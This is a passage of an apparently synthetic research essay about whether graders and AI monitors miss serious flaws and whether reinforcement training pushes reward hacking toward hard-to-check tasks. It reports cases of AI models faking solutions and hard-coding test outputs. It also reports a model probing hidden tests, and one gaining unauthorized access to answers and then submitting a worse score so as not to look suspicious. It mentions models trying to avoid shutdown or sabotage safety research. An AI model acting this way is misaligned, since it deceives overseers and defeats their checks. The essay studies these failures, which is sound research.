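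Even so, only 15 of the reviewers recommended accepting the paper. When a paper has ten major errors, a reviewer has ten chances to find a reason to reject it. If reviewers had a one-in-three chance of catching each error independently, fewer than 2% would miss all ten. If the paper had only one major error, two thirds of reviewers would miss it, and both members of a pair would miss it 44% of the time. Graders can therefore be good at rejecting work with many major errors and still accept most work that is sound except for one fatal flaw. As AI models improve, more of their failures may be of that kind.

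Later experiments also found that reviewers missed most major errors. In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation to a paper. Reviewers commented on an average of two. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues gave about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, three papers with nine major errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference.

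These reviewers were unpaid and short of time, and current AI systems may well be more thorough. Saldivar and Slivinski's AI judges caught most of the mistakes planted in written proofs, but that experiment did not compare major mistakes with minor ones.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. An AI checker found more of these errors when it first split each paper into small steps with explicit assumptions than when it read the paper as a whole. On shorter proofs from competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the errors. The longer papers are a more realistic test, but the collection includes only errors that someone eventually noticed.

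### Can AI judges tell how serious a flaw is?

A grader can detect a flaw and still accept the output because it rates the flaw as minor. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested how well AI judges assess severity. The researchers used an AI model to insert failures, such as leaked passwords, deleted files and ignored instructions, into records of real programming sessions. Sixteen AI models then rated the severity of the failures in 2,904 of these records on a scale from 1 to 10.

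The judges mostly ranked the failures in a sensible order. Ratings by the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order. A more elaborate group of AI models produced the reference ratings, given full details of what the researchers had inserted. Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 reference ratings they checked by hand, but the judges and the models that produced the reference ratings could still share biases.

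A judge that ranks well can still underrate serious failures. In one session, a user asked an AI agent to fix a bug and write some tests. The agent also ran the company's full data-processing system, which changed live data in ways that were hard to undo. The reference rating was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, partly because the bug fix was correct and the system had run without errors. Opus 4.8 gave it a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7.

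Opus 4.8 detected the flaw but rated this session below 7, so a company that reviewed only sessions rated 7 or more would not look at it. Apollo found that Claude models often discounted violations in this way, particularly when the work looked local or internal. Only 45 of the records had a severity of 10, so there is little evidence either way at the top of the scale.

Some companies now include severity when they measure how well AI systems review code. DoorDash gives a critical flaw a weight of 4 and a low-severity one a weight of 0.5. Its own reviewing system found 504 real flaws, about three times as many as the 164 found by a simpler system. But the share of flaws it found, counted by weight, was less than twice as high (53.6% compared with 30.7%). If these figures cover the same flaws, the additional ones were mostly milder than those the simpler system found, which would support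 the claim that large flaws are easier to notice. However, DoorDash's heaviest weight is only eight times its lightest. If a critical flaw does a hundred times as much harm as a low-severity one, a system could score well on this measure and still let through most of the possible damage.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to tell serious errors in mathematical proofs from minor ones. One model proposes as many possible errors as it can, and another, the validator, decides whether each one is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects a proof only if the validator confirms a serious error, so it can search aggressively for errors without rejecting sound proofs over small slips.

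The researchers trained the validator by rewarding it when it correctly judged whether a proposed error was serious. They then compared methods at settings where each rejected no more than 5% of valid proofs. Every method used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model.

| Method | Miss rate, university competition problems | Miss rate, research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-style voting by repeated judges | 62% | 64% |
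| Separate search and validation | 30% | 42% |
| The same, with a trained validator | 10% | 38% |

Splitting the work helped on both competition and research problems, but training the validator helped much less on research problems. The training data included other competition problems but no research problems from this test, which may explain part of the difference. These miss rates count only invalid proofs, so every miss means that a proof with a fatal flaw was accepted. Even the best version accepted more than a third of the invalid proofs on research problems.

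### Rechecking a proof of 15,000 pages

Almost all these studies can count only the flaws that researchers planted or found. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof largely avoids this problem. People or AI systems rewrite an argument in a formal language, and a program then checks every step. Once the whole argument passes, researchers can see which parts of the original needed repair.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had put the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into a form a computer can check. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The human proof that lists them all is about 15,000 pages long. The recheck exposed errors in the published arguments, but most of them were minor, and the theorem still holds.

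This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view. The original proof was extremely hard to check, and very few people could follow more than part of it. If serious errors were concentrated where checking is hardest, we would expect to find some that invalidated large parts of the argument. Instead, the mistakes that expert authors, reviewers and later readers missed mostly did not affect the result.

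But mathematicians had been using the classification theorem for decades before Axiom Math checked it. Each use could have exposed a false result by leading to a contradiction, and specialists had long been rewriting and simplifying the proof. The errors that remained in 2026 had survived all of this, and harmless errors are more likely to survive it than harmful ones.

The proof had at least one serious gap. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the classification was complete, although the work on one large family, the quasithin groups, was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages. The theorem turned out to be true, but a complete recheck in 1985 would have found this gap, which took two decades to fill.

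A grader in training has no such history, because it usually scores an output within minutes, before anyone has used it. New proofs are therefore a fairer comparison. Nie and colleagues used their system, this time with stronger AI models, to review 11 recent mathematics papers from OpenAI, each presenting a solution to a major problem. They found mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. Every paper's main conclusions still held after revisions.

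That result also favors the optimists, since none of these papers had been in use for decades. But 11 papers are too few to rule out a substantial rate of fatal errors. If one in five such papers had a false main conclusion, a sample of 11 would still include none of them about 9% of the time. The review also couldn't count mistakes that Nie and colleagues' system missed.

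## Does training move errors to where they do the most harm?

Most of the studies so far counted the flaws that a grader accepted in a batch of finished work. In training, the policy changes in response to the grader, so the flaws can shift to different tasks. Pessimists expect them to shift towards tasks the policy cannot do, because faking increases its reward the most there. Researchers have produced versions of this effect in the laboratory. With the errors that real graders make, whether the effect occurs seems to depend on whether the policy can find a trick that works repeatedly.

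### Learning from a task the policy cannot do

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task it cannot solve. The grader rejects seven honest failures and accepts the eighth attempt, a convincing fake. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm described at the start, the fake gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. Training then makes faking more likely and honest effort less likely.

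Suppose the same grader accepts the same kind of fake on an easy task, along with six honest solutions, and rejects one attempt. Each of the seven accepted attempts gets an advantage of +0.38. The push towards the fake is a seventh as strong as before, and each of the six honest solutions gets the same push. If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

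Even when the policy stays fixed, hard tasks produce most of the accepted errors because the policy fails at them so often. Training adds to these errors if faking earns more reward than honest work. Suppose the grader passes 30% of fakes and 5% of honest failures. On a task the policy solves 90% of the time, honest work earns an average reward of about 0.90 and faking earns 0.30. On a task it solves 1% of the time, honest work earns about 0.06, while faking still earns 0.30.

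If a policy meets the two tasks equally often and can't tell them apart, it scores higher by always being honest than by always faking (0.48 against 0.30). If it can tell them apart, it scores highest by doing the easy task honestly and faking the hard one (0.60). Training can therefore move errors towards hard tasks even when faking scores worse on average, and the risk grows as policies get better at judging what they can do. An audit made up mostly of easy tasks would find few of these errors.

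The policy must first happen to produce a fake that the grader accepts. If the grader rejects all eight attempts, the advantages are again zero. But rare successes are enough to start the process. If the grader accepts one fake in a hundred, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one accepted fake.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. The policy's first attempts to cheat failed and it largely stopped trying, but later it tried again and succeeded, most readily when reward for honest work was scarce. In another experiment, models had to find the rule that sorted a set of examples, but the checker tested only whether each example had the right label. Some trained models listed the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

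### Random errors and repeatable ones

Random errors have very little effect on what a policy learns, because they don't reward any particular kind of wrong answer more than another. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

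In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grader errors with repeatable ones. They trained small models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. The models started at about 20% accuracy and could reach about 90% with a perfect grader. Random errors mostly just slowed this improvement.

The damage lasted when the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but when it was "python", the policy wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader.

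Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, their term for the average advantage that a perfect grader would give outputs containing a pattern. It is negative when the pattern tends to appear in bad outputs. Patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common from the start. If they were rare at first, they usually disappeared, because correct answers earned reward more often.

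The policies in this experiment could always earn some reward honestly. On a task that a policy cannot do at all, every attempt is equally wrong, so no pattern is worse than average and there are no correct answers to reward over the trick. Egashira and colleagues did not test such tasks, but it seems to follow that a trick that would disappear on ordinary tasks could persist on impossible ones.

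The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained policy would be. One version of the grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy trained with it ended up worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. A reviewer who questions bad news but not good news makes the same kind of one-sided error.

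Using a perfect grader at every tenth training step was enough for the policy to recover from the milder errors, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trick alongside correct work. Developers may not have such a grader for work that is hard to check.

### Training on leaky software tests

Egashira and colleagues built their errors into the grader, whereas Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the study of short programming exercises mentioned earlier, used errors that were already there. Each exercise originally came with about three tests, and another project later added about 105 more.

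Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, rewarding one copy with the original, leaky tests and the other with the additional tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang also repeated the procedure with models from two other families, which had 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Zhang registered the main tests and their criteria before seeing the results.

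In the main family, the copy trained on leaky tests received 8.37 points more reward than the other copy. On 292 exercises that neither copy had trained on, it ended 0.20 points behind. The 90% interval for that gap runs from −0.42 to +0.74 points, so any loss of skill was probably below one point. Both copies did better than the untrained model.

Some of the extra reward went to bad code. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false acceptances in the main family and found real bugs in 47.57% of them. In most of the others, the additional tests had rejected acceptable code, tested inputs the exercise did not allow, or timed out. In the other two families, 45% and 63% of false acceptances had real bugs. These figures depend on judgment, and the main family's figure fell from 69% to 60% to 48% as Zhang tightened the rules for calling a program wrong.

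But training did not make the problem worse. In the main family, false acceptances made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang then trained the two smaller families for 800 steps and again found no growth, although for the smallest model the test was probably too weak to detect a rise of about four percentage points.

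This counts against the pessimistic account, because the conditions for it were partly present. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed, every accepted program was a false acceptance, so all the positive reward went to programs that failed the additional tests. The likely explanation is that these programs shared no trick that the policy could learn. On the exercise that produced the most persistent bugs, all 55 buggy programs were different, and their bugs were ordinary mistakes that three tests happened to miss.

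The false acceptances were also concentrated on exercises with weak tests, and an exercise's difficulty made almost no further difference. False acceptances made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on exercises that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, compared with 2.1% on exercises with no known leak. Repairing the worst 18 sets of tests would remove about half of the false acceptances. Finding those 18 takes only 16 sample programs per exercise, but it also requires a second, more thorough set of tests, which a health ministry does not have for a memo.

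The experiment shows that ordinary gaps in tests need not corrupt a policy, but it is much less clear how far that extends to today's systems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to recognize a weak test or write a deliberate fake, and a function of a few lines leaves little room for a fake. Zhang makes no claims beyond this scale.

### Longer projects and weaker graders

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 much larger programming projects, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but the researchers withheld tests that used the same features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between pass rates on the visible and withheld tests shows how much the visible tests overstated the quality of the work.

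The gap at the 90th percentile widened by about 27 points (28 in the paper's summary) for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points in projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those over 25,000 lines.

One agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. It first wrote a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure selected it because of its higher visible score. This is consistent with the hard-task mechanism, in which honest work scores too low to compete.

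Such deliberate fakes were rare, though. More often, features worked separately but failed together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Stronger models also had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, as optimists would expect.

Part of the growth may come from how the researchers built the tests. The shortest projects had 53 visible tests on average and the longest had 54, although the longest contained about nine times as much code. Real projects may well have thin tests too, but the result then reflects test coverage as much as difficulty. Adding visible tests for combinations of features narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database, but on the compiler the gap rose by 25 points. All these agents had finished training, so the study shows what happens when a search selects for test scores, but not what a policy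 would learn from being trained on them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of growth during training. The researchers trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI grader scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. A panel of three stronger models then checked which criteria the answers really met.

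With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the errors increased. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the policy's newly credited criteria at the first check and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

This share can rise even if the policy becomes no more deceptive. The policy may first meet the criteria it can meet honestly, after which most of the remaining credit is available only through grader errors. This is the hard-task mechanism operating within a single answer. The errors did hurt performance on a separate medical test, where the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

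However, the kinds of error barely changed. Throughout training, both graders gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for claims that an answer only implied, and for answers that were merely on the right topic. These results don't support the prediction that training produces increasingly subtle flaws.

The stronger grader could not correct a fault in the rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that 90.2% of the rubric weight in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues rewarded answers for including something. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

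So training reduced omissions, which the rubrics counted, and increased false statements, which they mostly did not. A false statement in medical advice can easily be worse than an omission. Neither figure measures harm, but of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing training replace less serious flaws with more serious ones.

### When people are the graders

An older experiment seemed to show the same thing with human graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved the work more often.

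After training, human graders missed 65.1% of wrong answers about the stories with one reward model, up from 41.0%, and 70.2% with another, up from 46.7%. They missed 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. The trained models invented supporting evidence and wrote less readable programs that still passed the simple tests people tried.

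Other researchers later found serious problems in the code. The reward models were not given the stories, and the policy was given only the beginning of each one, which in about 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have identified a correct answer, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing. Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate and realistic.

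The critics repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model and the full stories. The result reversed, and accuracy rose above 70%. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, whose task description was incomplete about 35% of the time.

The original experiment is now weak evidence for either side. Its policy faced questions it could not answer and a grader that could not check them, so the result might look like an accidental demonstration of the hard-task mechanism. But an impossible task and a poor grader evidently do not always produce the effect. When the critics shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, that model learned almost nothing and still did not exploit the reward model.

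### Following the grader

A policy could also learn a general habit of giving graders what they reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in capability-focused training, which included no safety training.

A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader usually behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, so the researchers had to separate the two goals. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking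 a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In tests of harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code, later versions also tended to choose the option the grader favored more often, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

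Højmark and colleagues did not measure how often o3's graders had been wrong, so the result doesn't show that false acceptances caused the change. It does bear on where errors would end up, because a model that follows the grader will do worse work where checking is weaker, even if it never practised a particular trick. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented training tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and that this distinction grew during training. The selective faking described earlier needs an ability of this kind. But o3 is an old model, and later safety training might weaken the habit.

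### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers can observe part of the mechanism directly by giving a finished model tasks that nobody can do. An honest model has to report failure, and any apparent success is a fake. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, gives these rates for two models from early 2026:

| Impossible task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
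|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every case, and telling it not to cheat worked much better. It still faked one programming task in five after being told directly not to.

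Later results are mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In peralice's informal tests, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so their results can't be treated as one trend.

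A high rate of fakes on impossible tasks is consistent with the idea that training rewarded fakes where honest work failed, but doesn't establish it. A model might have picked up the habit elsewhere, and these tests don't show whether a training grader would have accepted the fakes. Cheating can also be hard to detect. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

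### Can cheating spread from trivial tasks?

A policy can learn more from a training exercise than how to do similar exercises, so false acceptances in training could do harm even if most of them happen on exercises whose results nobody uses.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) trained models on about a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem stuffed with the words a grader looks for. The models went on to cheat in new settings and to prefer graders who knew less. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although the examples involved neither. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other situations and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research.

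Højmark and colleagues found something similar with their own method. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

A few examples of cheating can be enough to get some models to cheat. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers first trained six models on a set of examples, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The others cheated little or not at all. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat.

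These experiments share a limitation. *School of Reward Hacks* used examples of deliberate cheating that people had designed, and the model in Anthropic's experiment had been told about ways to cheat beforehand. An ordinary false acceptance is often just a bug that nobody noticed. Zhang points out that such bugs lack the element of cheating that seems to drive the spread, although Zhang's experiment did not test this. If that is right, how trivial a task is matters less than whether the policy could recognize what it did as cheating.

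Some evidence for this comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. The model may still cheat, but it is less likely to become worse in other ways. Højmark and colleagues describe the protection as partial.

If cheating does spread, developers could train it away on simple tasks, where it is easiest to catch, before it reaches work that matters. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A model that follows its graders might learn only that these particular graders punish cheating, and keep cheating wherever it predicts that it won't be punished.

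## Is the work that is hardest to check also the most valuable?

The pessimistic view depends on higher-stakes work being harder to check, and nobody seems to have measured whether it is. Some of the most prized mathematical results of 2026 had almost perfect graders, but people may never find out whether an important judgement about research strategy or long-run policy was right.

The pessimistic view is about stakes, meaning how much harm an error could do, which is different from how valuable the work is if it's correct. A new battery design could be worth billions if it works, but a company that tests a sample first loses little if it doesn't. A corrected dosing table for a common drug may be only slightly better than the old one, yet a wrong entry could kill someone.

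### Why work is hard to check

Work can be hard to check for very different reasons, and more effort removes only some of them.

| What makes checking hard | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It takes a lot of labour or computing | Rechecking millions of lines of code | Money |
| Few people have the skills | Judging a definition in advanced algebra | Money, though training a specialist takes years |
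| The outcome comes late | Whether a pension reform leaves people better off in 30 years | Waiting |
| A realistic test would be dangerous | Whether a very capable AI would abuse real power | Safer substitutes, which may mislead |
| Nobody sees the alternative | Whether a cancelled research project would have worked | Trials, if similar decisions come up often |
| Experts disagree about what is good | Whether a theory of AI behaviour is real progress | Possibly nothing |

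The mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a case of the first kind in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Lean is a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. The company then lent him a machine that could process the code, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

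Late outcomes are a harder problem to solve with money. AI developers can learn something from users who complain weeks later or from code that breaks after release, and they could ask users after six weeks which advice had worked. But important decisions are often rare, and their results are slow to appear. A ministry would need the results of about 150 decisions to have a good chance of telling an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing between two options. If it makes ten such decisions a year and each takes five years to play out, the answer arrives after about twenty years, long after the adviser or AI model has been replaced.

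AI graders should help most when they already have the relevant facts. *LLM verification* (2025), an essay on how AI may change the role of reputation, separates properties that human judgement settles from properties that depend on the outside world. An AI model can easily check the first kind, such as whether an economics paper is clear. But even a more capable model could not tell whether the paper's proposed policy works if nobody has collected the data. The essay contrasts economics with mathematics, where even someone with no qualifications can show that a breakthrough is correct.

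### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was among the hardest and most famous open problems in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a thousand lines an hour would need more than eight working years to read it.

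The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of these checkers checked the whole exported proof in about 28 minutes.

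Buzzard notes that Lean had recently had a soundness bug, which can let an invalid proof through. Using several independent checkers reduced this risk, because a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass all of them.

So one of the hardest problems to solve had one of the most reliable graders. This is strong evidence against assuming that graders will do badly on problems that are prestigious or hard to solve. It is weaker evidence about how graders do when the stakes are high. A false proof would have misled mathematicians who built on it, but probably nobody would have been hurt. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) give a rating of "none" to the practical value of a weaker result about the same function. That result removes the need for randomness from some algorithms, but the randomized versions were already fast.

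Since 2017, Mozilla's Firefox browser has included some cryptographic code with machine-checked proofs. A flaw in that code could expose the private data of many millions of people, and the engineers could state precisely what the code had to compute.

### The 722 manuscripts

Only some of the work in OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 has such a grader. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to release more code as it obtains it.

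OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Buzzard confirms that none of the three had Lean code.

That fits the idea that errors remain in work that no reliable grader has checked, but it is only one error. Even if Lean code made no difference, a single error would have a 55% chance of being in a manuscript without it. Leech and colleagues also count 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

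The withdrawals do show that a flaw can become more serious after a grader has let it through. The sign error spoiled three papers, when in an isolated paper it would have spoiled only one. Another manuscript in the release answers a famous question about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. When Leech and colleagues wrote about it, the answer depended on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 5% chance of a fatal error, the conclusion would have a 14% chance of failing. Work that many others rely on therefore deserves more checking than its own error rate suggests, but a grader who scores one paper at a time may not know what others will build on it.

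### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement as written is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

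A false formal statement is harmless because nobody can prove it, but a true statement that is weaker than the one intended is dangerous. One OpenAI manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed that the code verified the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

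A proof checker cannot detect that a formal proof proves the wrong statement, however severe the error is. Suppose 1,000 formal proofs are flawed, 950 because a step is wrong and 50 because they prove the wrong statement. A perfect checker rejects the 950 and accepts the 50, so it misses 5% of the flawed proofs overall but all of those that prove the wrong statement.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much people still have to read when Lean checks the proofs. They examined ten results that OpenAI had published with Lean code in August. The proofs were 379 times as long as the statements, so a reader had to check less than 0.3% of the material. But the statements relied on 218 newly written definitions, even where Mathlib already had experts' versions of basic concepts. A reader had to compare each new definition with its usual meaning.

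One result was a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Its statement was only 223 lines long. A critic soon objected that the example lacked a property the conjecture requires. Others found an apparent error in the criticism, and four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved. Few people know both the relevant mathematics and Lean well enough to settle it. OpenAI's records listed the code as reviewed by AI agents.

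Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with a result from May, when an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. Although the August results had a far stronger mechanical check, experts were willing to work through the May result.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine can settle, even in principle, whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A mechanical comparison needs a formal version of the question, and someone then has to check whether that version is faithful. This argument rules out a proof of faithfulness, but an AI model could still judge the match as a human expert would, with some chance of error. Researchers could measure how often it misses a mismatch.

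This problem mostly didn't affect the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was already in Mathlib, where specialists had examined it before Alpöge's proof appeared. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof. Fame helped, since people had good reason to define an important problem carefully in advance, but it isn't always enough. The Hodge conjecture is about as famous, yet a recent attempt to state it in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

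### High stakes and late answers

Choosing which research to do better supports the pessimists' view that the work hardest to check is also the most valuable. A Lean checker can confirm a theorem but can't show whether it was worth proving. Two days after the Riemann proof was released, KIberblick reported that nobody had yet understood it, and people will have to understand it to learn what else its methods can do. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI, which suggests that it also sees a need for people to understand them.

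In applied research, a bad choice can do more than waste time. Suppose a government puts $500 million into one approach to a vaccine and turns down another that would have worked two years sooner. The funded project may produce respectable papers throughout. Officials never see what the rejected team would have done, so a grader who scores the funding recommendation may never learn that it was wrong.

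Safety assessments of very capable AI, the case that Bowkis and colleagues examined, combine high stakes with several of the difficulties in the table. Long-run policy is similar, though governments can sometimes try a reform in a few regions first.

These examples show that the link can exist, but other examples point the other way. Experts disagree about wallpaper and wine, where a grader's mistake does little harm. Engineers can calculate whether a beam will carry its load, and a mistake there can bring down a building. Nobody has taken a representative sample of the work people want from AI and rated both the stakes and the difficulty of checking.

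A link between high stakes and difficulty of checking could also emerge over time, even if none exists now. Suppose there are 100 kinds of work, half of them high-stakes, and half of each group is easy to check. Stakes and checking difficulty are then unrelated. Developers first automate the 25 kinds that are both high-stakes and easy to check, because these are worth the most and suit training best. Of the 75 kinds left, all 25 high-stakes ones are hard to check, compared with half of the 50 low-stakes ones. If developers then train models on the remaining work, the high-stakes tasks will be the harder ones to check, as pessimists fear. Better checks could prevent this, as Lean did for much of mathematics.

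### What prices can and cannot tell us

Market prices may be one measure of a task's stakes, and two sets of tests published in 2025 use real or estimated prices. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, at a median price of about $200. People judged whether an AI agent's version was at least as good as the freelancer's. OpenAI's *GDPval* covers tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare AI work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI estimated each task's value from the time it takes and the usual wage.

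Neither the *Remote Labor Index* nor *GDPval* shows whether graders did worse on expensive jobs, because both report agreement for all jobs together. In the *Remote Labor Index*, graders agreed with each other about 94% of the time, but the best agent at launch passed only 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each passed a random 2.5% would agree 95% of the time. In *GDPval*, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

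Even a breakdown by price wouldn't quite show how much is at stake, because a price based on hours and wages measures what the work costs to produce. At $50 an hour, the memo on closing a rural hospital might cost $800 and a promotional video $5,000, though a bad memo could lead to deaths. Prices can also rise because work is hard to check. Clients who can't judge a consultant's advice may pay extra for a good reputation, so harder-to-check work could be more expensive even if bad advice did no more damage than other bad work.

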